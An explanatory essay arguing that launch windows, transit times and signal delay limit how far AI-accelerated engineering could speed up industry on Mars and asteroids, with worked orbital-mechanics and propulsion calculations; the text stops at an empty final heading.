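# Transit times, launch windows and signal delay as limits on the pace of space industry

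## The claim that distance sets the pace

Industry beyond Earth would consist of mines, refineries, power plants and factories on the Moon, on Mars, on asteroids or in open space. Almost none of it exists yet. Its first machines must come from Earth by rocket, and the people who send a machine to Mars wait a long time to learn how it worked. A spacecraft can leave for Mars on a low-fuel route only about every 26 months, during a span of dates called a launch window. The flight then takes months. Signals from the machine travel at the speed of light and take up to 22 minutes to reach Earth.

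These delays attract little notice while engineers need years to design and build each craft. Artificial intelligence may shorten that work, which would make the delays a larger share of the total time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, noted that AI agents had already written programs such as a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person many weeks or months. The tasks were very well specified and the results imperfect. Software is also the easiest case, because a program and its test run on the same machine and almost nothing is lost when an attempt fails, whereas a drill for Martian ice gets its real test on Mars.

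If AI comes to do years of engineering work on equipment such as drills in days, the slowest remaining steps may be waiting for a launch window, flying, and waiting for results. Elon Musk gave a similar reason in February 2026 for putting the Moon ahead of Mars. The pacing claim is that, past some point, faster thinking no longer makes industry beyond Earth grow faster, because distance sets the pace.

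### The opposite expectation

Some people who expect AI to take over research expect no such floor. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026) quotes Cotra's forecast that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent things far faster than people could, and "a year or two into this process" would probably have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". In an interview published in February 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, Cotra used a longer horizon and gave a "pretty good chance" of 10,000 years' worth of progress by 2050. The two forecasts are compatible because the first one's "year or two" begins only when AI agents run the research.

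A year or two is less than one wait between Mars windows, but the forecast conflicts with the pacing claim less than that comparison suggests, because engineers could develop a very fast ship on Earth and in Earth orbit without visiting Mars. Once flying, the ship would cut the trip from months to days. The pacing claim can therefore hold only until someone has such a ship, and only for what people or machines must learn at the destination.

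Denain and Ho, giving their own views in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, find one part of the bold forecast plausible, that automated AI research would quickly produce AIs far better than human experts. They doubt the next part, that a great many such AIs would develop almost any technology within a couple of years, because it assumes that a shortage of excellent workers is the main limit on technology. A nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, so the time an invention takes must depend on what it is. They complain that almost nobody has tried to work out those times.

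The Epoch AI essay proposes doing this by choosing a technology, defining it concretely, stating what the AI can do, and then estimating how long the work would take or what it would consume. The assumption about AI might be, for instance, that each copy can replace a remote worker and needs the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip. The only public example the essay could cite is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy rich in robots could double in weeks. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's study of self-copying interstellar probes comes close, but it lacks an explicit assumption about AI. They used a probe design from the 1980s and a procedure for dismantling planets, and concluded that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the reachable universe.

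Denain and Ho argue that it is possible to set a floor on what minds far beyond ours could do, even if nobody can predict exactly what they would manage. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build something in a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. Orbital mechanics sets an upper limit on the pace. Intelligence cannot shorten a delay that follows from the positions of the planets, so part of the answer for off-world industry does not depend on forecasting AI. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky reasoned in a similar way in 1903, when he derived an equation for rocket motion and showed that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successful examples like this to make their point.

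*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper that Will MacAskill co-wrote for the research organisation Forethought, gives the best general reply to the pacing claim. It expects a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. The paper grants that research would speed up less where experiments are slow or costly, or must be done one after another. But it argues that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest fields need not stop it. Abundant thought would also let researchers learn more from each experiment, and simulation would replace some experiments. To be conservative, the paper raises its estimate of the growth in research effort needed for a century of progress in a decade from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

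That is a fair argument about technology as a whole, but it carries less weight for an asteroid mine, which needs its own drill to work whatever the average rate of human progress. The tenfold allowance is also the wrong kind of correction here, since research effort cannot bring the next Mars window forward. Better experiments can, however, reduce the number of trips.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that AI progress has no strict "speed limits". Even if that is right, the claim that distance sets the pace of space industry can still be true, because that claim is about freight.

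### One iteration cycle

Engineers improve a machine by rounds. They design it, build it, deliver it, try it, and use what they learn in the next design. For a machine that must prove itself away from Earth, one such iteration cycle takes

time = design + build + wait for window + transit + test + report

Intelligence shortens design directly. It also shortens testing where the time is spent deciding what to try next, but a bearing that has to survive a year of dust may need to be tested in dust for close to a year. It shortens only part of building, because AI can perhaps plan a factory in an afternoon, but people or machines must still pour the concrete and cut the metal.

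A queue for a rocket also belongs to the build term. The Space Review describes a market in which some rockets are grounded, others are late, and customers who find a ride to orbit are likely to pay a premium. More rockets would end that wait. They would not shorten the wait for a launch window, which depends on the motion of two bodies around the Sun, although a ship with spare propellant can leave somewhat outside the dates that require the least. Transit time depends on both physics and the engine, so intelligence can shorten it only through a better engine that someone has built and flown. The signal reporting the result travels at the speed of light and can't be made faster.

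### What makes a place hard to reach

A car burns fuel for every kilometre it drives, but a spaceship can coast and needs propellant only to change speed or direction. Engineers therefore measure the difficulty of a trip by its delta-v, the total change in velocity the ship must make. Leaving low Earth orbit for Mars takes a delta-v of about 3.6 km/s.

Specific impulse measures how efficiently an engine uses propellant. A figure of 450 seconds, about the best for chemical engines, means that a kilogram of propellant can produce a force equal to its own weight on Earth for 450 seconds. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, calculated the effect on a trip that needs a 10 km/s change in velocity. At 450 seconds, a ship must start out 9.64 times as heavy as it finishes, and the difference is all propellant. At 900 seconds, a target for nuclear engines, the ratio falls to 3.11,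 and at 3,000 seconds, typical of electric engines, to about 1.4. But an electric engine accelerates a ship slowly, because a megawatt of power produces only about 44 newtons of thrust, the weight of about 4.5 kg on Earth.

The path between two circular orbits that needs the least fuel is usually the Hohmann transfer, half of an ellipse that touches both. A spacecraft bound for Mars takes 259 days to travel this path, so it must launch when Mars is on course to reach the meeting point at the same time. The next such opportunity comes once Earth, which orbits faster, has gained a full lap on Mars. Astronomers call this interval the synodic period.

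Signal delay is distance divided by the speed of light. A signal from the Moon takes about 1.3 seconds to reach Earth.

| Destination | Transit time | Time between launch windows | Signal delay, one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 3 to 5 days | Days to weeks | 1.3 seconds |
| Near-Earth asteroid (orbit at 1.1 times Earth's distance from the Sun) | About 6.5 months | About 7.5 years | 50 seconds to 17 minutes |
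| Mars | About 8.5 months | About 26 months | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Main asteroid belt (2.7 times Earth's distance) | About 15 months | About 15.5 months | 14 to 31 minutes |

Transit times beyond the Moon are for Hohmann transfers, and the two asteroid rows assume circular orbits in the same plane as Earth's. Real asteroids have tilted and elongated orbits, and trips to them vary widely. Still, the rows show that a nearby orbit does not mean frequent launch windows. An asteroid that circles the Sun at nearly the same rate as Earth takes years to return to the same position relative to Earth, while windows to the slower, more distant asteroid belt open more often than windows to Mars.

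Signal delay is trivial beside such figures for a single report, but it adds up when a distant operator must see the result of each command before sending the next. With Mars at its farthest, a test of 1,000 such steps would involve about a month of waiting. Control by feel fails at much shorter distances. According to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), it becomes less stable as the delay approaches human reaction time, and beyond low Earth orbit a machine needs its own collision avoidance and commands at the level of whole tasks. AI that makes decisions on the spacecraft reduces the waiting by making most of the messages unnecessary. *Space AI* (2025) also gives intermittent contact and limited bandwidth as reasons for moving decisions on board.

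### A cycle to Mars

Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates how soon a second craft can reach Mars if it may leave only after the first has been shown to work there. If the first craft flies for 259 days and its demonstration on the surface takes half a year, the second arrives at the earliest 2.88 years after the first left Earth. If the demonstration takes 687 days, one Martian year, the figure rises to 5.04 years because the second craft misses a launch window. Turyshev's second craft carries a crew, but the same timing applies to one carrying a better drill.

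His sum leaves out the time to redesign and rebuild. The flight and a half-year test take about 14.5 of the 26 months. A team that then needs three years to produce an improved machine launches it 52 months after the first. If AI and good factories cut those three years to 11 months, the improved machine leaves at month 26, which halves the cycle. Cutting the 11 months to a week would not shorten the cycle further, because the machine would still have to wait until month 26. The pacing claim is therefore compatible with a large initial gain from AI, but not with continuing gains.

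### Latency and throughput

Long transit times do not limit how much cargo can reach Mars. A container takes about five weeks to sail from Shanghai to Rotterdam, which is the route's latency. If a ship with 20,000 containers docks every day, the throughput is 140,000 containers a week. Doubling the number of ships would double the throughput without shortening the voyage. Shopkeepers hardly notice the latency until a container arrives with the wrong goods and the replacements take another five weeks to ship.

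By Turyshev's figures, a settlement of 1,000 people would need at least 1,529 deliveries if all of its equipment and starting stocks came from Earth in 20-tonne loads. At 100 successful landings per launch window, the deliveries would take 16 windows, more than 32 years from first to last. Two windows would be enough with 1,000 landings per window, or with 100 if the settlers' machines made nine-tenths of the equipment from local material. Industrial effort, which AI might multiply, can thus remove three decades from the delivery schedule, but it does not shorten the 2.88 years between a launch and the arrival of its tested successor.

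Running many experiments at once can partly make up for long delays. A company could send 20 different diggers in one launch window and learn from all of them after one flight, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* relies on abundant AI to run experiments in parallel in this way. But if the first 20 diggers strike an unexpected layer of ice, a new digger designed in response has to go on a later flight.

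How strongly distance sets the pace therefore depends on how many rounds must happen in sequence. If each generation of a machine must wait for results from the last, five generations would take more than nine years to reach Mars, and two would take under three, even if each new machine were always ready for the next launch window. Intelligence could save the most time by making the later rounds unnecessary. The number of rounds also stops mattering once machines on Mars can build their own successors, because each new generation no longer has to wait for a launch window and a flight from Earth. By some estimates, such an industry could double in months or even weeks.

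## How often launch windows open

The time between launch windows depends on how quickly Earth laps the destination as both go round the Sun.

### Earth laps its neighbours

Earth completes one circuit of the Sun a year. A body with an orbital period of P years completes 1/P of a circuit in the same time, so each year the gap between them changes by |1 − 1/P| of a lap. The synodic period, S, is the time this difference takes to add up to a whole lap:

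S = 1 / |1 − 1/P| years

Mars takes 1.88 years to orbit the Sun. Earth gains 0.468 of a lap on it each year, so the two planets return to the same relative position every 2.14 years, or about 780 days. A planet's orbital period follows from its average distance from the Sun, by a rule that Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century. The period in years equals the distance, in multiples of Earth's, raised to the power 1.5.

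| Destination | Average distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Orbital period (years) | Laps Earth gains per year | Synodic period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceres, in the main asteroid belt | 2.77 | 4.60 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.47 | 2.14 |
| Bennu, a near-Earth asteroid | 1.13 | 1.20 | 0.16 | 6.1 |
| An asteroid just outside Earth's orbit | 1.01 | 1.015 | 0.015 | 67 |

Ceres moves so slowly that Earth catches up with it again soon after completing one orbit. S is more than a year for any body outside Earth's orbit. By contrast, an asteroid at 1.01 times Earth's distance from the Sun falls behind Earth by only about five degrees a year, and halving the gap between the two orbits would roughly double the wait.

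This is a problem for industry because the asteroids with the most Earth-like orbits are often the easiest to reach. In *Ultra-Low Delta-v Objects and the Human Exploration of Asteroids*, Elvis, McDowell and colleagues (2011) looked for asteroids that a ship could reach from low Earth orbit, matching speeds on arrival, with a total change in velocity (delta-v) of less than 4.5 km/s. The most common delta-v for near-Earth asteroids is about 6.65 km/s, and the lower requirement at least doubles the payload. Only 65 of the 6,699 objects known in March 2010 qualified. Nearly all had Earth-like orbits, and most had synodic periods of 20 years or more. The easiest to reach, 2006 RH120, requires 3.8 km/s and has a synodic period of about 21 years. However, an asteroid with a long synodic period can still be very hard to reach if its orbit is steeply tilted.

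### A window to Mars

A Hohmann transfer between two circular orbits has one best departure time. A ship that leaves a few days early or late needs only slightly more delta-v, because delta-v changes slowly near its minimum. But Earth gains almost half a degree on Mars every day, so after a month the alignment is off by 14 degrees and the delta-v needed is rising fast. The launch window is the range of dates on which a given rocket can still send a given ship. A news article, *NASA's Twin ESCAPADE Spacecraft Use Innovative 'Loiter Orbit' for 2026 Mars Journey*, puts its usual length at roughly two weeks. A more powerful rocket or a lighter ship can extend that to several weeks.

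Mission planners find the dates on a chart called a pork-chop plot, which usually has the departure date along the bottom and the arrival date up the side. For each pair of dates, a computer finds the path from Earth on the first date to Mars on the second, and the delta-v that path requires. Contour lines join pairs that require the same delta-v, as they join points of equal height on a map. The pairs with low delta-v form blobs shaped a little like pork chops. Foster and Daniels (2016), in *Mission Opportunities for Human Exploration of Nearby Planetary Bodies*, drew such plots with trip length up the side instead of arrival date, and each blob represented one launch opportunity.

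A planner reads the usual version by picking the contour that matches what the ship can do. The left and right edges of that contour are the first and last possible launch dates, and its bottom and top are the earliest and latest arrivals. Trips of equal duration lie on the same upward diagonal.

On a plot for Mars, each chop normally has two parts. The lower part holds quicker trips that go less than halfway round the Sun, and the upper part holds slower ones that go more than halfway. A ridge of trips that need much more energy separates them, because Mars's orbit is tilted by 1.85 degrees relative to Earth's. A ship coasts in a plane that contains the Sun, its starting point and its end point. If Earth at departure and Mars at arrival are almost exactly opposite each other, and Mars is slightly above or below the plane of Earth's orbit, the only plane that fits is steeply tilted. The textbook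 half-ellipse is therefore often a bad choice, and ships fly slightly less or more than half a circuit instead.

One alignment can also allow more than one route. Foster and Daniels found that a ship on a two-year orbit round the Sun can pass Mars on its way out or on its way back, which gives two launch opportunities seven months apart in every synodic period. These routes suit a crewed flyby. They are much less suitable for freight, because the ship would pass Mars at about 9 km/s, more than three times the arrival speed of a Hohmann transfer, and stopping would be very difficult.

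Some Mars windows are better than others because Mars's distance from the Sun varies between 1.38 and 1.67 times Earth's. If a ship meets Mars at its closest point to the Sun, a half-ellipse transfer takes 237 days and leaving low Earth orbit takes a speed change of about 3.5 km/s, ignoring the tilt between the two planets' orbits. At the farthest point, the figures are 281 days and 3.8 km/s. But Mars moves fastest at its closest point, so the ship has more speed to lose on arrival. This matters less if the ship brakes in Mars's atmosphere.

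Earth completes 2.135 orbits in one synodic period, so each alignment falls about 49 degrees further round the Sun than the last. Seven synodic periods take just under 15 years and bring the alignment almost full circle, so the favourable window of May 2018 should have a close counterpart in spring 2033. A favourable window lets each ship carry more, but it does not shorten the wait of about 26 months for the next window.

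### Windows to asteroids

Near-Earth asteroids seem at first to offer more frequent launch windows. In *The Need for Speed in Near-Earth Asteroid Characterization*, Galache, Beeson and colleagues (2015) calculated the synodic periods of all 9,723 known in March 2013. Almost 80% had periods under three years, and only 5% had periods over ten.

Galache and colleagues studied when telescopes could see each asteroid again, and their census gives little information about which ones a ship would have enough delta-v to visit. S is under three years only if an asteroid's average distance from the Sun is more than 1.31 times Earth's or less than 0.83 times. Most asteroids at those average distances that also come near Earth have elongated orbits, and matching their speed takes a lot of delta-v. S exceeds ten years only if the average distance is within about 7% of Earth's, and the targets that need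 the least delta-v are in this range.

The 5% figure is probably also too low. Elvis and colleagues point out that asteroids with very Earth-like orbits spend most of their time in the daytime sky, where surveys cannot find them. Galache and colleagues suspect that some may go undetected for decades. The catalogue has grown about fourfold since the census.

A long synodic period also delays preparations. Before NASA sent a craft to Bennu, astronomers had followed the asteroid by telescope for 15 years and by radar on three separate returns. But they had tracked 1999 AO10, a candidate for a crewed trip, for only a month, and the best chance to observe it again would not begin until the end of 2025, three months after the proposed launch. The astronomer Brian Marsden told Elvis and colleagues that he would not send the mission if nobody found the asteroid during a poorer opportunity in 2019.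 Small asteroids are especially difficult to find again because they are typically 100 times fainter on later returns than at discovery.

Better telescopes can shorten this part of the wait. Elvis and colleagues proposed a survey from a Venus-like orbit, where a telescope would circle the Sun faster than Earth does and overtake the slow-drifting asteroids sooner. Three passes would take 4.8 years. The survey would let a company choose its target before the launch window opened, but it would not make the window open earlier.

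The synodic period is only an average. The formula assumes constant speed on circular orbits in the same plane, but an asteroid on an elongated orbit speeds up near the Sun and slows down far from it. Each time Earth catches up, the asteroid is on a different stretch of its orbit, sometimes close to Earth's path and sometimes tens of millions of kilometres outside it.

Orbital tilt makes the windows even more uneven. A tilted orbit crosses the plane of Earth's orbit at just two points, and to stay with the asteroid, a ship must tilt its own path to match. Near Earth's distance from the Sun, this takes a velocity change of about 0.5 km/s for each degree. The average tilt of near-Earth asteroids' orbits is about 14 degrees, according to Elvis and colleagues, and matching that in a single burn would take more than 7 km/s.

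Flying past an asteroid is enough for a camera survey and much easier than stopping there, which mining equipment has to do. The asteroid 1994 PC1, at least a kilometre wide, has an orbit tilted by 33.5 degrees, which makes stopping there impractical. But in January 2022 it crossed the plane of Earth's orbit close to Earth, and Foster and Daniels calculated that a crew could have flown past it and returned within 90 days. They examined 7,054 known asteroids for the decade from 2015 to 2025 and found that, for 3,144 of them, a one-year round trip could include a flyby with a velocity change of less than 1 km/s after leaving Earth. They found no one-year trip with a stop that required so little.

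#### The case of 2000 FJ10

The asteroid 2000 FJ10 shows how misleading S can be. It is about 130 metres across and fairly easy to reach, requiring 4.6 km/s from low Earth orbit. Its average distance from the Sun is 1.32 times Earth's, which gives it a synodic period of 2.9 years and puts it among the 80% of asteroids that return often. In *Physical and dynamical characterisation of low ΔV NEA (190491) 2000 FJ10*, Christou, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2012) searched for trips on which a ship could match the asteroid's speed by changing its own by no more than about 1 km/s.

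The paper reports launch windows about three years apart, each allowing a one-year flight out, a one-year wait at the asteroid and a one-year flight home. In its worked example, a ship leaves in autumn 2008, arrives in autumn 2009, departs a year later and reaches Earth in October 2011. At that pace, a mining company could improve its machine every three years.

But this century the good windows fall into two groups, one from 2000 to 2012 and the other from 2047 to 2059. The asteroid completes almost exactly two orbits for every three of Earth's, so for a while it passes close to Earth every third year. Because the ratio isn't exact, the meeting place drifts. After about 15 years, Earth is no longer in the right place when the asteroid comes near its orbit, and a good alignment takes decades to return. The company would get four or five rounds, then have to stop for 35 years or pay much more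 for each trip.

#### Eighty Earth-like targets

If a company restricts itself to near-Earth objects with the most Earth-like orbits, its targets will have synodic periods that average 36 years and range from 12 to 276. These figures come from *Low-Energy Round-Trip Trajectories to Near-Earth Objects Using Low Thrust*, by Beolchi, Pontani and colleagues (2026). Of the 38,533 near-Earth objects known in June 2025, they selected the 80 that stay between 0.9 and 1.1 times Earth's distance from the Sun and whose orbits tilt by no more than five degrees.

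The study looked for slow routes that use little propellant and leave Earth's neighbourhood through L1 or L2. These points lie about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, one towards the Sun and one away from it, and a craft there can orbit the Sun in step with Earth. For departures between 2035 and 2040, the study found such routes to 22 of the 80 asteroids. For eleven of them, a craft could stay at least 100 days and still return within five years of departure. The calculation assumes that all the orbits lie in one plane, so the counts are a first estimate.

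The asteroid that Beolchi and colleagues found most accessible, 2022 OB5, also has the longest synodic period, 276 years. It drifts only 1.3 degrees a year relative to Earth, so it stays nearby for years at a time, and the researchers found trips to it throughout the five-year span. Launch windows for an asteroid in an Earth-like orbit are therefore very rare but can last for years. A company could visit 2022 OB5 several times in the late 2030s, but if the orbit stayed as it is, the next good chance would come in the early 24th century.

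### Many targets against one

A company that will accept any suitable asteroid waits much less. An asteroid that lines up with Earth every S years, its synodic period, adds 1/S alignments a year to the total. Eighty targets with an average synodic period of 36 years therefore give at least 80/36, or about 2.2, alignments a year. The average gap between alignments is under six months, though the company might wait decades for a particular asteroid.

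How often a ship can leave for an asteroid depends on how much it can change its velocity. Foster and Daniels counted the asteroids at which a crew could have stopped for 20 days during a one-year round trip between 2015 and 2025. With up to 7 km/s of velocity change after departure from Earth, they found 107, or about one every five weeks. With a limit of 3 km/s, they found nine, or roughly one a year. They used the asteroids known in 2010, and the list has since grown more than fivefold, so the same search should find more today.

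Elvis and colleagues advise choosing a first crewed target with a launch window of three to six months, because new rockets are often late. If no such target exists, several good targets with windows close together could take its place, provided the flights are similar enough for the same ship.

Having many asteroids to choose from helps prospecting most. A company with a stock of identical probes could launch to one asteroid after another, several times a year. A working mine gains little, because a spare part has to go to the asteroid where the machine broke.

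Improving a machine falls between those two cases. Engineers could test a drill on one asteroid and its successor on another a few months later, which would speed up development considerably. That works well if the two asteroids are alike, but they may not be. Elvis and colleagues note that about half of the asteroids between 100 and 250 metres across rotate in less than two hours, some in only minutes. If the second drill failed, the cause could be the new design or the different conditions, and the engineers would have to work out which.

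### Launching early and waiting in space

A company bound for Mars cannot switch to another target, but it can launch on one date and set off for Mars on a later one. NASA did this with ESCAPADE, a pair of small spacecraft that will study how the solar wind strips away Mars's atmosphere.

NASA's twin ESCAPADE spacecraft, Blue and Gold, launched on 13 November 2025, when Earth and Mars were on opposite sides of the Sun. The Museum of Science says a direct trip takes 6 to 10 months inside a window and possibly years outside one. The two spacecraft instead spent nearly a year on a long loop in the region of L2. Newsroom America's *Rocket Lab's Twin NASA ESCAPADE Spacecraft Set Course for Mars* (2026) reports that they fell back towards Earth in November 2026 and reached almost 40,000 km/h. They passed Earth on 7 and 9 November, and each fired its engine for about nine minutes at its closest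 point.

The timing of the burn saves propellant because a craft's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a given delta-v adds more energy to a fast craft than to a slow one (the Oberth effect). ESCAPADE is the first mission to use a powered Earth flyby to head for Mars. *ESCAPADE probes complete powered Earth flybys, head for Mars* (Jspace News, 2026) reports that both craft are on target. David (2026), in *ESCAPADE Probes*, gives their arrival dates as 7 and 9 September 2027.

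NASA says that future missions on this type of route could launch "nearly anytime" and queue in space until the planets line up. A pad that launches one freight ship a week can send two or three in a two-week window. If ships can wait in space, the same pad can send about 110 between one window and the next. The number of launches that fit in a window would then no longer limit how much freight a company can send, and the company would not need many extra pads that stand idle for two years at a time.

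It does not get spacecraft to Mars any sooner. Blue and Gold will arrive 22 months after launch, at about the same time as a craft that launched in November 2026 and flew directly. A queue of 110 ships would also leave for Mars within the same few weeks and arrive roughly together.

Waiting near L2 also adds a risk, because a spacecraft that develops a fault there can't go back to the workshop as it could before launch. Rob Lillis of the University of California, Berkeley, who leads the mission, told Space.com in *Live long and loiter* that if the engines had failed to light at the flyby, the craft would have had to wait two more years.

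Launching early can set back a company that is trying to improve its machines. In the Mars cycle based on Turyshev's figures, the first machine's test results arrive at about month 14.5. A successor launched at month 14 to join the queue would leave before then. Its operators could still send it new software by radio, but its hardware would be no better than the first machine's.

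## Trip time against propellant and power

A Hohmann transfer to Mars takes about 259 days. The ship flies half of an ellipse that touches Earth's orbit at one end and Mars's orbit at the other. If Earth's distance from the Sun is 1, Mars's is 1.524, and the average of the two is 1.262. By Kepler's third law, raising that average to the power 1.5 gives the period of the full ellipse, 1.418 years. Half of that is 0.709 years, or 259 days.

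A ship on a Hohmann transfer to Mars fires its engine briefly at the start and then coasts, so a more efficient engine would save propellant but not shorten the 259-day trip. To arrive sooner, the ship has to leave Earth faster. It then follows a larger ellipse that crosses Mars's orbit at an angle, and it reaches Mars long before the far end of the ellipse but with more speed to lose.

### Faster with chemical engines

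Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation gives the price of the extra speed:

starting mass / final mass = e^(delta-v / exhaust speed)

Here e is about 2.72, and the exhaust speed in metres per second is the specific impulse times 9.81. SpaceX hopes for a specific impulse of 380 seconds from the engines of Starship, the large reusable ship it is developing. That is an exhaust speed of 3.7 km/s, so every additional 3.7 km/s of delta-v multiplies the starting mass by 2.72.

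In *3 months transit time to Mars for human missions using SpaceX Starship* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Kingdon calculated how Starship could reach Mars in 90 days. The table compares that trip with two slower ones, for a ship that weighs 100 tonnes empty, carries 100 tonnes of cargo and uses 0.5 km/s to land. The figures for the slower trips are based on circular orbits and Turyshev's speeds for the half-ellipse. Those for the 90-day trip are based on one of the best launch windows of the 2030s.

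| Trip to Mars | Burn to leave Earth orbit | Speed on reaching Mars, before any braking | Braking burn before entry | Propellant | Cargo as share of departing mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 259 days | 3.6 km/s | 5.6 km/s | None | 400 tonnes | 17% |
| 180 days | 3.7 km/s | 7.0 km/s | None | 420 tonnes | 16% |
| 90 days | 4.6 km/s | 9.7 km/s | 3.0 km/s | 1,560 tonnes | 6% |

Cutting the trip from 259 days to 180 takes very little extra propellant. In a good year such as 2033 it takes none, since Kingdon's figure for a 180-day trip is 3.57 km/s, the same as for the half-ellipse between circular orbits. Cutting another 90 days almost quadruples the propellant, mostly because of the braking burn at arrival. Without that burn, the 90-day trip would need only about 590 tonnes. The burn adds nearly 1,000 tonnes because the ship must carry the propellant for it from Earth. A heat shield that could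 survive entry at 9.7 km/s would therefore save more propellant than any chemical engine could.

Kingdon's plan sends two crewed ships on the fast route and four cargo ships on a slow one. Each crewed ship takes on 15 loads of about 100 tonnes of propellant in Earth orbit, and each cargo ship takes on four. The expedition needs about 45 launches, which would take two to three months at the rate SpaceX was launching its smaller Falcon 9 rocket in late 2024. The ships would leave on 30 April 2033 or 15 July 2035, and Kingdon found no later departure with a similarly low delta-v until April 2048.

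The plan depends on refuelling on a scale that no one had demonstrated when Kingdon wrote. Scientific American puts a full load at 10 to 20 tanker flights. Turyshev cites a March 2026 audit of the lunar version of Starship, which described a target of one refill about every six days. At that rate, 15 refills would take three months, as long as the flight.

The ship may also turn out heavier than planned. *About feasibility of SpaceX's human exploration Mars mission scenario with Starship* (Maiwald, Bauerfeind and colleagues, 2024) added up the parts of a ship for 12 people and estimated its empty weight at 204 tonnes, including margins, where SpaceX aims for 100. With that ship, 1,200 tonnes of propellant and a maximum entry speed of 7.5 km/s, the shortest possible trips were 177 days in 2029, 122 in 2033 and 112 in 2035. Some of the extra weight was radiation shielding and life support,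 which a cargo ship can leave out. But reducing the weight saves little time. Cutting the ship and its crew supplies from about 210 tonnes to 150 shortened the fastest 2033 trip by only ten days, while the largest possible payload rose by a third.

Entry into the Martian atmosphere is the least certain part of the trip. In Kingdon's simulation, peak heating at Mars is less than half of what the ship's tiles could radiate away. Kingdon checked the model against capsules, but it is simple and, according to the study, cannot settle whether the ship would survive. In *Missions to Mars with the Starship Could Only Take Three Months*, Kingdon told Universe Today that Starship could make the trip in about three months in any launch window, but that even SpaceX probably doesn't know how fast the ship can safely hit the atmosphere.

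### Ships limited by power

A chemical engine gets its energy from the propellant, which limits the exhaust speed. An electric engine gets its energy from solar panels or a reactor and can throw propellant out many times faster. It then uses far less propellant, but its thrust depends on how much power the ship can generate:

thrust = 2 × power / exhaust speed

Doubling the exhaust speed at the same power halves the thrust. A high specific impulse therefore saves propellant without necessarily shortening the trip.

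Adding power shortens the burn less than proportionally, because the ship also has to push the heavier power plant. In an example by Turyshev, a ship with 100 tonnes of cargo and structure changes its velocity by 10 km/s at a specific impulse of 3,000 seconds. The engine must run for 343 days with a 1-megawatt plant weighing 10 tonnes, and for 62 days with a 10-megawatt plant weighing 100 tonnes. Even with unlimited power from plants of this type, the burn would take 31 days. That limit depends on specific power, the watts produced per kilogram of power plant.

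#### The best exhaust speed

An example ship starts at rest, travels 150 million kilometres (Earth's distance from the Sun) and stops, ignoring the Sun's gravity. Propellant makes up 50% of its starting mass, and a power plant that produces 100 watts per kilogram of its own mass makes up 30%. The remaining 20% is cargo, engine and structure. If all the power goes into the exhaust, the ship has 30 watts of exhaust power per kilogram of starting mass.

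At a specific impulse of 2,000 seconds, this ship uses up its propellant in 37 days of thrust, reaches at most 7 km/s, and takes 274 days. At 3,800 seconds it takes 202 days, the shortest time possible with a constant exhaust speed. At 6,000 seconds the thrust is so weak that the engine has to run the whole way, and the trip takes 251 days with a quarter of the propellant left over. A shorter trip needs a higher top speed, so the best exhaust speed rises as the trip gets shorter.

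#### Why half the time takes eight times the power

To cover the same distance in half the time, the ship must go twice as fast. That takes four times the energy, and the power plant has half as long to supply it, so it must produce eight times the power. If the plant can't get heavier, its specific power must be eight times as high.

The exact trip time follows from the thrust formula. A ship of mass m and acceleration a, with exhaust power P, uses propellant at a rate of m²a²/2P. If it may use half its starting mass, the total of a² over the whole trip (its integral over time) comes to 2P, where P is the power per kilogram of starting mass. The smallest total that lets a ship travel a distance d in a time T and stop at the end is 12d²/T³. Setting the two equal, with 30% of the starting mass in a plant of specific power p, gives

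T = (20 d² / p)^(1/3)

With d in metres and p in watts per kilogram, the example comes to 16.5 million seconds, or 191 days. To make the trip in that time, the ship must vary its exhaust speed during the flight. Its thrust falls steadily to zero at the halfway point and then builds again in the opposite direction.

Moeckel's 1972 NASA report, *Comparison of Advanced Propulsion Concepts for Deep Space Exploration*, derived the same law for a simpler flight plan. The ship accelerates steadily for a third of the trip, coasts for a third and brakes for a third. The example trip takes 198 days on that plan. Losses matter more than the flight plan. If only 65% of the electricity becomes exhaust power, the 191-day trip takes 220 days.

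The example's plant is slightly better than present ones. *High-temperature photovoltaics for solar-electric Oberth maneuvers* (2026) gives about 79 W/kg for today's solar-electric systems, and *Propulsion Trades for a 2035-2040 Solar Gravitational Lens Mission* (2026) uses the equivalent of 67 W/kg as a representative nuclear case. Those values would lengthen the trip to 206 and 218 days, respectively. Shortening it to 95 days would require 800 W/kg, and 48 days would require 6,400 W/kg. Even a tenfold improvement in power plants, which would be a great achievement, would cut the trip only to 89 days.

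Real trips differ from the example in two ways. Ships and planets move round the Sun at tens of kilometres per second, so on a slow trip to Mars the Sun's gravity shapes the whole route. And a ship with weak engines has to spiral out of Earth's gravity, which raises the delta-v. *Project CERES* (Worden and Kennedy, 2026) puts the delta-v from low Earth orbit to an orbit round Ceres at 21.6 km/s for an electric ship and 10.2 km/s for a rocket using short, strong burns in the best launch window.

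Ceres has no atmosphere to slow an arriving ship, so a chemical ship must brake with propellant. Worden and Kennedy calculate that a single-stage chemical ship could deliver only 3.4% of its departing mass in the best window between 2032 and 2042, after a trip of a little over a year. An electric ship needs far less mass at departure, but with tens to hundreds of kilowatts of power its trip takes four to ten years. Matching the chemical ship's time would take at least 1.5 megawatts, and the most powerful reactor yet flown in space produced about 6 kilowatts. Worden and Kennedy, who favour nuclear thermal rockets, recommend electric ships for "time-insensitive bulk cargo".

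### Why freight goes slowly

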